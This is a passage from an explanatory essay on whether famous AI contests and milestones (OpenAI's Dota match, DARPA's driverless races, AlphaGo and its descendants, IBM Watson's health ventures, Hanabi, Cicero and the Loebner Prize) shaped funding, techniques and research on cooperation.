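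The two decisions roughly indicate what the association was worth to Microsoft, which was prepared to lose $15 million on it but not $150 million. They also show that a contest against people can discourage a funder. Zander reported that the company's publicists understood its policy as "we don't want 'machines beating humans'". Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, suggested that OpenAI work on extending human intellect instead, but sensed little interest.

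Accounts of Microsoft's part in the first match differ. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* quotes Musk's lawyers, who wrote that Musk phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing and that Nadella agreed. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 of the court documents, reports that Nadella promised only to discuss the request, that Microsoft eventually declined, and that OpenAI went to Google. The lawyers may have been describing a smaller favour before the match. On the day of the win, Musk thanked Nadella for Microsoft's help, though he could have meant the 2016 discount.

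By the time Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, its reasons had little to do with Dota. GeekWire quotes an email from that June in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described being "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella later testified that Microsoft chose OpenAI for its work on large language models. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company a month before it beat OG, so the victory can't explain the new structure. The victory may have helped OpenAI's reputation with Microsoft, but GeekWire quotes no email that gives it as a reason for the investment.

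One donation could be more closely connected to Dota 2. PC Gamer reports that Gabe Newell, head of Valve, which makes the game, gave OpenAI more than $20 million. Newell was also the only member of OpenAI's informal advisory board in 2018. The article doesn't say when or why he gave the money.

Earlier milestones influenced what OpenAI chose to work on. In February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Harry Shum, who ran AI research at Microsoft, thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions", perhaps because of DeepMind. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that Dota and AlphaGo had validated learning by self-play, and called DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program the two major demonstrations of the past five years. The founders evidently measured themselves by such events, but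 most of their investors' money came later and for other work.

### The driverless races

DARPA's driverless vehicle races offered cash to the winners, unlike OpenAI's match with Ishutin. They were also meant to help meet a goal Congress set in 2000, that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. Congress allowed DARPA to award prizes.

| Year | Course | Prize | Result |
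|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | $1 million | Nobody finished; the best of 15 vehicles covered just over 7 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five of 23 finished; Stanford won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | Six of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon won |

The first race was a public failure, but that clearly didn't scare people away. Applications rose from 106 teams for the 2004 race to 195 for 2005, though DARPA had doubled the prize, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from publicity. For 2007 DARPA made the task harder. The vehicles had to obey traffic laws, park, and merge with other moving cars, some driven by humans, though they met no pedestrians or traffic lights. The agency also gave 11 teams development contracts of up to $1 million each,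 committing about three times as much through contracts as through the prizes.

The competitors' later careers are the best evidence that the races mattered. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The project became Waymo, which now sells driverless taxi rides. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Bryan Salesky, another member of the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Argo AI, to which Ford committed $1 billion in 2017.

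David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, entered the early driverless races and then built a spinning laser scanner that measured distances in every direction at once. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried one, and Velodyne became a leading supplier to the new driverless-car industry.

Private money took longer to arrive. Kerry and Karsten (2017), in *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, counted about $80 billion of investments and acquisitions between August 2014 and June 2017. That boom started seven years after the last race. By then deep learning had made computers much better at recognising objects, and Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads. Investors were responding to those developments at least as much as to the 2007 race.

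Research on driverless vehicles began before the races. DARPA had paid for some in the 1980s, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van crossed the United States with a computer doing about 98% of the steering. Researchers in the field could have joined Google without a contest. But the 1995 drive led to no comparable industry, whereas the races brought together engineers from many universities and companies, required them to build complete vehicles by a fixed date and showed employers which of them could do it. The case for a lasting effect is stronger for the races than for Go or Dota, and it rests more on people and equipment than on publicity.

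### What economists have found about prizes

When an event happens only once, we can't know what would have happened without it. Economists have studied older prizes, where they can compare fields that won with similar fields that didn't.

*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) studied the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 in London, where juries gave medals to the best exhibits. After the exhibition, American inventors took out 40% more patents in technologies that had won medals than in those exhibited without winning. The difference remained after the study allowed for earlier trends in each technology, in case juries had picked technologies that were about to take off anyway. The medals carried no money, and Moser and Nicholas concluded that publicity was the likely reason for the difference.

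*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the yearly farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Like DARPA, the Society announced its prizes in advance. For part of that period it rotated the categories on a fixed schedule, so it couldn't just choose whatever was already fashionable. Prizes brought in more entrants and better patents, and medals had more effect than cash. Inventors switching from other work could not explain the whole increase, which suggests that contests can add to total inventive effort.

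A study of modern science, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021), bears most closely on the criticism of showcase milestones. It compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics that had no winner. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers. Differences in funding did not account for the growth. Recognition can therefore change what researchers work on even where it doesn't change budgets, which fits the evidence from OpenAI better than an explanation based on investors.

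All three studies cover many prizes across many fields, and few of those prizes resembled a televised match. AlphaGo's match was far more famous in some countries than in others, and AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?* used this difference to study public interest in AI. It grouped countries by how often people there had searched Google for "AlphaGo", then tracked searches for AI. In March 2016, searches for AI jumped in the countries where more people had searched for AlphaGo and stayed level in the others. In a later ranking of interest in AI, four of the top five places were in East Asia.

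The method itself would produce some of that jump, since a person reading about the match would naturally look up both terms. The later ranking is better evidence, but without a ranking from before 2016 it can't show that the match put those countries on top. The figures also can't cover China, the subject of the largest claims about AlphaGo, because too few people there use Google. Comparing public AI budgets in the same two groups of countries before and after March 2016 would test the funding claim directly.

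## Did the winning techniques prove useful elsewhere?

DeepMind could defend the AlphaGo project by pointing to what its methods did later, even if the match had brought in no money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes this case in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), an essay for the match's tenth anniversary that credits AlphaGo's approach with later advances in mathematical proof, computer algorithms and biology. Some of the systems behind these advances use AlphaGo's methods almost unchanged, while others have little in common with it except the company that built them. A contest can also produce trained staff, money or the confidence to try something harder, but those benefits are different from a reusable technique.

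### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training, followed by a search during the game.

1. A *policy network*, which proposes moves, studied 30 million positions from an online Go server and learned to predict what a strong player would do next. It was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program.
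2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, until the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A *value network*, which judges positions, learned to predict the winner from the board alone. At first the researchers trained it on whole human games and it simply memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share an outcome. They then gave it 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.
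4. During a game, the program explored a tree of possible continuations, using the networks to decide where to look and how good each position was.

The search has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and promising moves it has hardly tried. For each move, let *Q* be the average result so far, *P* the probability that the policy network gives it and *N* the number of times the search has tried it. The program picks the move with the highest *Q* plus a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). In this made-up example, the bonus is exactly that fraction.

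| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The program tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B's average stays the same, its bonus falls to 0.10 and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo judged a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, crude playout to the end of the game. This combination won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. Although the network trained by self-play was stronger, the search worked better with the one trained to imitate people, probably because people consider a wider range of moves.

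AlphaGo itself reused earlier techniques. The best Go programs already used this kind of tree search, and AlphaGo's networks came from image recognition, so it treated the board as a picture of 19 by 19 points. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, co-wrote the AlphaGo paper.

### From Go to chess and proofs

AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version, kept the search but dropped the human games and the crude playouts, and merged the two networks into one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, turned this into AlphaZero by removing features that depended on the rules of Go, such as its use of the board's symmetry. The network gives both a set of move probabilities **p** and a predicted result *v*. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network to reduce

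(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>,

where *z* is the actual result and π<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of its attention that the search gave to move *a*. (A further small term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) The first part penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second penalises the network for proposing different moves from those the search preferred after looking ahead. The network therefore learns to guess at once what the search took time to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

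The researchers used almost the same settings to train AlphaZero on Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. After four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, examining 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. This is good evidence that the method could work beyond Go, especially as the rules of chess suit this kind of network less well. But the researchers had to train a new network for each game, and *Learning to Play* points out that one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

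Mathematics was a harder test. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its network proposes the next step and estimates how many remain, and a tree search explores the possibilities. The program loses one point for each step, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

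The team also had to add much that AlphaZero never needed. They first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The program also needed a huge supply of problems, because every theorem is a new starting point, whereas a game of Go always starts from an empty board. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even faulty translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

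At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two or three days to find each of its three proofs, practising on variations of the problem as it worked.

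Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and the technical papers support this. Four of the 20 people who wrote the AlphaGo paper also worked on AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues write that other relatives of AlphaZero found faster ways to sort data and multiply matrices. The link to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, is harder to judge, because Hassabis attributes its gold-medal performance in 2025 to an approach "inspired by AlphaGo" but doesn't explain which parts of AlphaGo it used.

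### What AlphaFold took from Go

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis presents protein structure prediction as the first big scientific problem DeepMind attempted after AlphaGo, and AlphaFold won him and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold's methods owe much less to DeepMind's work on Go than AlphaProof's do.

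*Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, explains that the 2018 version of AlphaFold used a network to predict the distances between amino acids, then adjusted the shape of the chain step by step to match those distances. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 replaced this design with two transformers, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Transformers are networks that learn which parts of their input are relevant to one another, and researchers first developed them for translation.

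| Part of AlphaGo | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that proposes moves | Kept | Proposes steps in a proof | None |
| Network that judges positions | Kept, as part of the same network | Estimates the steps left | None |
| Tree search | Kept | Adapted for proofs with several parts | None |
| Learning from its own games | Self-play only | Attempts at millions of problems | Learned mainly from known structures |

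Much of the rest came from biology. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart in the chain. Well before AlphaFold, researchers used this pattern by comparing related proteins, as *Starting at Go* describes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the paper on the second version, credits the approach's progress partly to the growth of a public database of protein structures and the rapid increase in genetic sequencing.

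Biologists also had a contest, held every two years, in which teams predicted the shapes of proteins and the organisers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on one of the contest's measures, against 92.1 for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson quote a structural biologist who thought the problem ideal for DeepMind because it already had "clear objectives and metrics", which science almost never has. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for the value of scored competitions than for the usefulness of Go.

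AlphaGo's main contribution was probably confidence. Hassabis recalls knowing "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science, though he is looking back ten years later and has a company to promote. Google had bought DeepMind two years before the match, so it didn't need the victory to start paying for research. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team after eight years, with its task largely accomplished, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

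### From Dota to chatbots

OpenAI Five did not use tree search. According to OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its network took in about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game and chose an action several times a second. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older versions, for a total of about 45,000 years of play over ten months. It earned rewards for winning and small rewards for useful things such as collecting gold and destroying towers.

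The training method was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much the program can change its behaviour after each batch of games. Let *r* be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* a measure of how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) *A*),

where "clip" replaces any value of *r* outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of it. If an attack that the program chose 10% of the time works well, PPO gives no extra credit for raising the probability above 12%. This keeps one lucky batch from wrecking a strategy that took months to learn.

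OpenAI later used PPO to train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score *s* that fits their choices:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)</sup>).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. PPO then adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way in 2022.

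PPO and learning from human preferences both originated outside the Dota project and were published before the match against Ishutin. OpenAI researchers published PPO in July 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. A month earlier, Christiano and colleagues had published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Self-play, the part of the Dota project that OpenAI's founders praised most, has no role in this kind of preference training. In 2023, researchers showed that a simpler method could learn from preferences without PPO.

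The Dota project showed that PPO worked at a very large scale. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers had generally expected such long games to need fundamentally new methods. OpenAI also used the same training code to teach a robot hand to turn a block. The staff moved on to language models. Jakub Pachocki, who led research on OpenAI Five, later led the development of GPT-4 and became the company's chief scientist. The Dota project's contribution to chatbots was mostly experience with large-scale training and confidence in it.

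### Watson goes to hospital

IBM tried a more direct kind of transfer with Watson, the system that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program first identified the kind of answer a clue required, such as a city or a president. It then searched a large store of text for possible answers and looked for evidence for each one. Dozens of scoring programs rated the evidence, and a statistical model trained on old questions combined their ratings into a level of confidence. Watson buzzed in only if its confidence was high enough.

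The quiz suited this design because IBM had thousands of past questions with known answers, and about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson still made strange mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports in the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence in that answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

IBM opened a health business in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data and software. Its best-known hospital project had begun earlier, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where Watson was supposed to help doctors choose treatments. The project cost $62 million and ended in 2016 with the system still not ready for patients. University auditors criticised how the hospital had awarded and managed the contracts, but stated that they were giving no opinion on the technology.

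Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained a different product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal documents showing that the doctors had used a small number of invented patients, and that specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. When hospitals elsewhere compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions, the two agreed for 93% of breast cancer patients at a hospital in India but only 49% of colon cancer patients at one in South Korea. These studies measured agreement with doctors, not whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice.

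Watson did better on a narrower task. At the University of North Carolina, a version that matched tumour mutations with published research found potentially significant details that experts had missed in 323 of 1,018 patients. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of the health business's data and software to an investment firm, reportedly for just over $1 billion.

### What separates the successes from the failures

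AlphaProof reused most of AlphaGo's design and AlphaFold reused very little, yet both succeeded. Watson's health products kept the famous name and some of the technology, but mostly failed. The new problem therefore seems to matter more than how much of the winning system a company reuses. AlphaProof could use Lean to check millions of proofs without human help, and AlphaFold had a large store of measured protein structures to learn from. But a cancer specialist may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and never finds out what a different one would have done.

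A clear score isn't enough if the data are poor. Koch and Peterson describe a 2017 competition to predict how children's lives would turn out, which used the same common task framework as speech recognition. The machine learning methods of the time could not overcome the shortage of data. Researchers can sometimes create a score where none exists, as they do in preference training by asking people to compare answers. This score measures what those people like, which may not be what is true or good for them. Poor management also contributed to Watson's failure, so the type of problem probably doesn't fully explain it.

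### Ideas that become useful late

Defenders of contests point to winning methods that proved useful later. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, worry about the methods that lose. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and came to serve another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can find new uses too, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. The paper argues that benchmarks impose a "tax" on such ideas by making it harder to publish or fund work that doesn't raise a score today.

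AlphaFold 2 is one of their best examples of an unexpected use. Its attention mechanism came from translation research, so in their view a breakthrough in biology depended on the AI field keeping its linguists. But machine translation was also one of the tasks DARPA chose for scored competition, so in this case the idea that proved useful elsewhere came from a field with benchmarks.

Their main historical example is the decline of neural networks before 2012. They say that support vector machines, a rival method, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, so researchers moved away from neural networks, which later became the foundation of the field. Koch and Peterson give more practical reasons. Researchers lacked fast chips and large datasets, and getting a network to work well took repeated attempts and a lot of fiddling. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop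 treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, blame gatekeeping against unpopular approaches, and say the availability of suitable hardware was a key reason for the later revival.

The dates also weaken the case against benchmarks. Neural networks were neglected longest after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book attacking an early version, but DARPA didn't introduce its common tests until the late 1980s. For most of that time, the opinions of a few prominent researchers mattered more than any score. A benchmark then persuaded the doubters in 2012.

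The second example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fake pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. The 2014 paper that introduced it did not claim that its pictures were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough". The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. At most, a promising idea was nearly rejected, and its acceptance shows that two years after AlexNet, reviewers were still willing to accept such an idea without a record score.

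Machine translation is the best of the three examples. Researchers proposed a neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. By then the statistical systems had been tuned for years, so a new method had to match that work before its scores looked respectable. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually showed the neural method was better, and that it also needed faster computers and more data. The example shows how scoring could delay a better method, but they don't estimate how much of the 17-year delay it caused.

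All these ideas eventually succeeded, so they can't show how many others disappeared for good. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe those losses, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will matter. They also cite a study of 110,000 papers that found the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, and that companies covered a narrower range than universities. Benchmarks may have contributed to this, but Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of computing and the success of deep learning may have too. A better test would compare fields with and without leaderboards and count how many papers in each were ignored for a decade before becoming important.

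### Remedies, and the case for staying narrow

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but reduce their power over careers and funding. They propose that conferences rank papers separately on several measures, such as novelty and performance, and accept the best from each list. Organisers could choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, as some research funders do with grants. Strong disagreement between reviewers would count as a sign that a paper might be important. They also want long-term funding and protected venues for exploratory work, and credit for researchers who test the field's assumptions without offering a better system.

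They argue that such places need not shelter bad research, because the work would still have to be excellent by some standard, and protection should have a time limit and a later review. If they are wrong, they say, the result would be only "some inefficiency", whereas without such places the field could miss discoveries it badly needs, above all in making AI safe.

AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of the freedom they had under DARPA's early grants, and Koch and Peterson think giving it up was largely the reason. A narrow goal left fewer possibilities to explore, and with a score, everyone could quickly see which attempts had succeeded. Koch and Peterson also describe drawbacks, including huge energy use and systems that nobody can explain. AlphaFold, for instance, can predict a protein's final shape, but it brought biologists no closer to understanding how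 the protein folds.

But the same history gives some support to Lotfi and colleagues' claim that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted". Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Yann LeCun built the forerunner of AlexNet in 1989. Scoring helped researchers recognise the value of both but produced neither. Reserving a modest share of funding for work that isn't scored therefore seems a reasonable precaution, though neither side has evidence on how large that share should be.

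## Were cooperation and conversation left out?

David Wilkins warned the 1991 chess panel that games are a poor setting for studying communication. The most famous matches since then, Kasparov against Deep Blue and Lee Sedol against AlphaGo, required no communication between the players. Iyad Rahwan, who studies how people and machines cooperate, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* that most human interaction is not zero-sum and that this was "somehow a blind spot for ambitious AI projects". Public contests may have encouraged the blind spot, but researchers also had a mathematical reason to start with zero-sum games.

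### Why self-play suits zero-sum games

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game in which a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who picks each option with probability one third will average 0 against any opponent.

A program can find a strategy like this by playing against itself. If one copy plays rock too often, the other learns to answer with paper, and the first has to play rock less. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) state in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play methods will reach a strategy that nobody can beat on average, given enough computing power. The program needs no examples of human play, and its win rate shows how well it is doing.

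Two programs trained separately may settle on different best strategies, but the minimax theorem guarantees that when they play each other, the average result is the same as if they had trained together.

Cooperative games have no such guarantee. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth.

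| | Partner pulls A | Partner pulls B | Partner pulls C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You pull A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **You pull B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **You pull C** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A program that trains with a copy of itself soon earns the full point, because both copies settle on the same lever. Whether that lever is A or B is a matter of chance. If a program that learned A then meets one that learned B, they score nothing together despite their perfect training records. Across many pairings of separately trained programs, the average score is 0.5, and with ten levers it drops to 0.11. Two strangers who thought about the problem would both pull C, the only lever that stands out, and get 0.9 every time. Ordinary self-play never finds this answer because C scores less than A or B in training.

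Human mistakes also cause trouble in cooperation. A program that has only played with perfect players is safe against a weaker opponent but may be a terrible teammate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. In a competitive game, the program expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when a human opponent slips. In the cooperative version, it tries for 8 points, which it can get only if its partner also makes the best move, but gets 1 when the human partner doesn't.

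### How many of the famous results were zero-sum?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that many of the most renowned results in multi-agent research came from games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. The list is accurate, but it covers only some of the showcase milestones. ImageNet, the desert races and the mathematical Olympiad were not two-player games, and they didn't test social skills such as negotiation either, so the adversarial form of some contests can't fully explain why those skills were left out.

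Team games are a partial exception. In five-a-side Dota, teammates share a goal while the two teams are in pure conflict. *Cooperating with machines*, a study of algorithms that form long-term relationships, observes that most AI milestones involved either competing with people or joining them as teammates with a common goal. Much of ordinary life falls between the two, in what game theorists call *mixed-motive* situations. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

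Pure conflict is rare even among very simple games. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players share some interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the players a reason to team up.

Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Machine learning researchers clearly favoured conflict more than the other groups did, but about 85–90% of their multi-agent citations still went to other papers. The keywords sorted papers only roughly, and the count doesn't show whether the preference for conflict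 grew after any particular match.

The famous victories may even have helped research on cooperation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* attributes the recent interest in the subject partly to AI's success in purely competitive games, which left researchers looking for something harder. Meta (2022) presented its negotiating program as the next step after Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the company's own poker program.

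In 2021 Dafoe and five colleagues called for a science of cooperative AI in *Nature*. According to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (Cheriton School of Computer Science, 2021), the six thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Chat models have since provided a test of that prediction.

### Hanabi and its imitators

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a successor to chess and Go. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build each colour in ascending order, scoring a point per card up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or spend one of eight shared tokens on a hint, such as "your first and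 third cards are red". Three wrong plays end the game.

Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good players also consider why a teammate gave each one. If a teammate uses a token to point out a single red card, that card is probably safe to play, because otherwise the hint would have been a waste.

The best learning program averaged 23.92 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, slightly ahead of the best program with hand-written rules. With five players, the best learning program averaged 16.80 after 20 billion turns of practice, while a program with hand-written rules averaged 24.89. When Bard and colleagues paired learning programs from separate training runs, some pairs scored almost nothing. One program had learned to use a colour hint to mean that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used colours to show which card to play.

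Hu and colleagues measured the same collapse and found a way to reduce it. A program trained with a leading method averaged 23.97 points when playing with itself and 2.52 with separately trained versions. The researchers then shuffled the colour names differently for each player during training, so that a private code based on "red" or "blue" would stop working. The score with separately trained partners rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the program also practised predicting which cards were playable.

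They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, none of them experts. The players averaged 15.75 points with the new program and 9.15 with a standard self-play program. The two games in each pair used the same deck but different people, and the new program did better in 15 of the 20 pairs. The trial was small, but the difference was large. Carroll and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and must avoid getting in each other's way.

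Hanabi became an influential benchmark without a famous match. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that most research on coordinating with strangers has used Hanabi. The game was convenient for the same reasons as Go. A computer can simulate a turn in about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the score makes progress easy to see, such as an improvement from 15 points to 16. However, these quick scores come from games between programs, and researchers who want to know how well people play with a program still have to recruit human players.

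Language models play Hanabi better with strangers than the specialised programs did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, most of them from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. With help tracking the clues, the best models averaged 15 to 18 points, below the 18 to 23 of experienced human players. Without that help, teams of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 11.3 and teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams that mixed the two models scored between those averages, whereas mixed teams of specialised programs would have played very badly. Nobody had trained the language models to play Hanabi together, but they had all learned from human writing and could presumably guess what another player meant by a hint.

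*Melting Pot*, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, covers mixed motives. It places newly trained programs in small video-game worlds with programs they haven't encountered before. In one world, apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river. Nobody can pick apples and clean at the same time, so each player gains by leaving the cleaning to others. The testers train a background population in advance, add the newcomers and measure the newcomers' average reward. The first release had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot* showed that researchers can score mixed-motive behaviour automatically, as long as all the participants are programs.

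Public tournaments have also moved in this direction. Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena in August 2025 with language models playing chess, and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them through discussion. The game rewards persuasion and spotting lies, but it is still zero-sum between the two teams.

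### Did Cicero win by talking?

Meta's negotiating program, Cicero, is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo for social skill. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War and fight over territory. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, with no obligation to keep their promises, and then all reveal their moves at once. An earlier Meta program that learned by playing against itself was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in games with several people, because it did not account for what human allies expect.

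Cicero combined a language model with a planner. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages. The planner predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation, then chose Cicero's move. Its training penalized straying too far from human habits. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters discarded those that made no sense or revealed too much.

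Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people, according to Meta. It sent about 130 messages a game, scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The league table counted results, so it could not show whether Cicero had won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two by running 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three players could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message brought an extra 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia brought an extra 2.8.

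Games between copies of Cicero probably understate the value of talking to people, because the copies can already predict one another well, while a person may refuse to help a silent neighbour. But Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games with human players. Cicero won nearly all of them. Even so, people could reliably tell which player was the machine, and Cicero was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. The score mostly rewarded strategy, even in a game researchers had chosen for its diplomacy.

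### The Turing test and the Loebner Prize

A public contest in conversation ran for almost three decades. It was based on a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, which both try to seem human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

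Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the Turing test. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, ten judges exchanged typed messages with a mix of programs and hidden people and ranked them by how human they seemed. Each year the highest-ranked program won a smaller prize, even if it came nowhere near passing. In the early years each program could limit the conversation to one topic. The 1991 winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused nonsensical replies, and half the judges took the program for a person.

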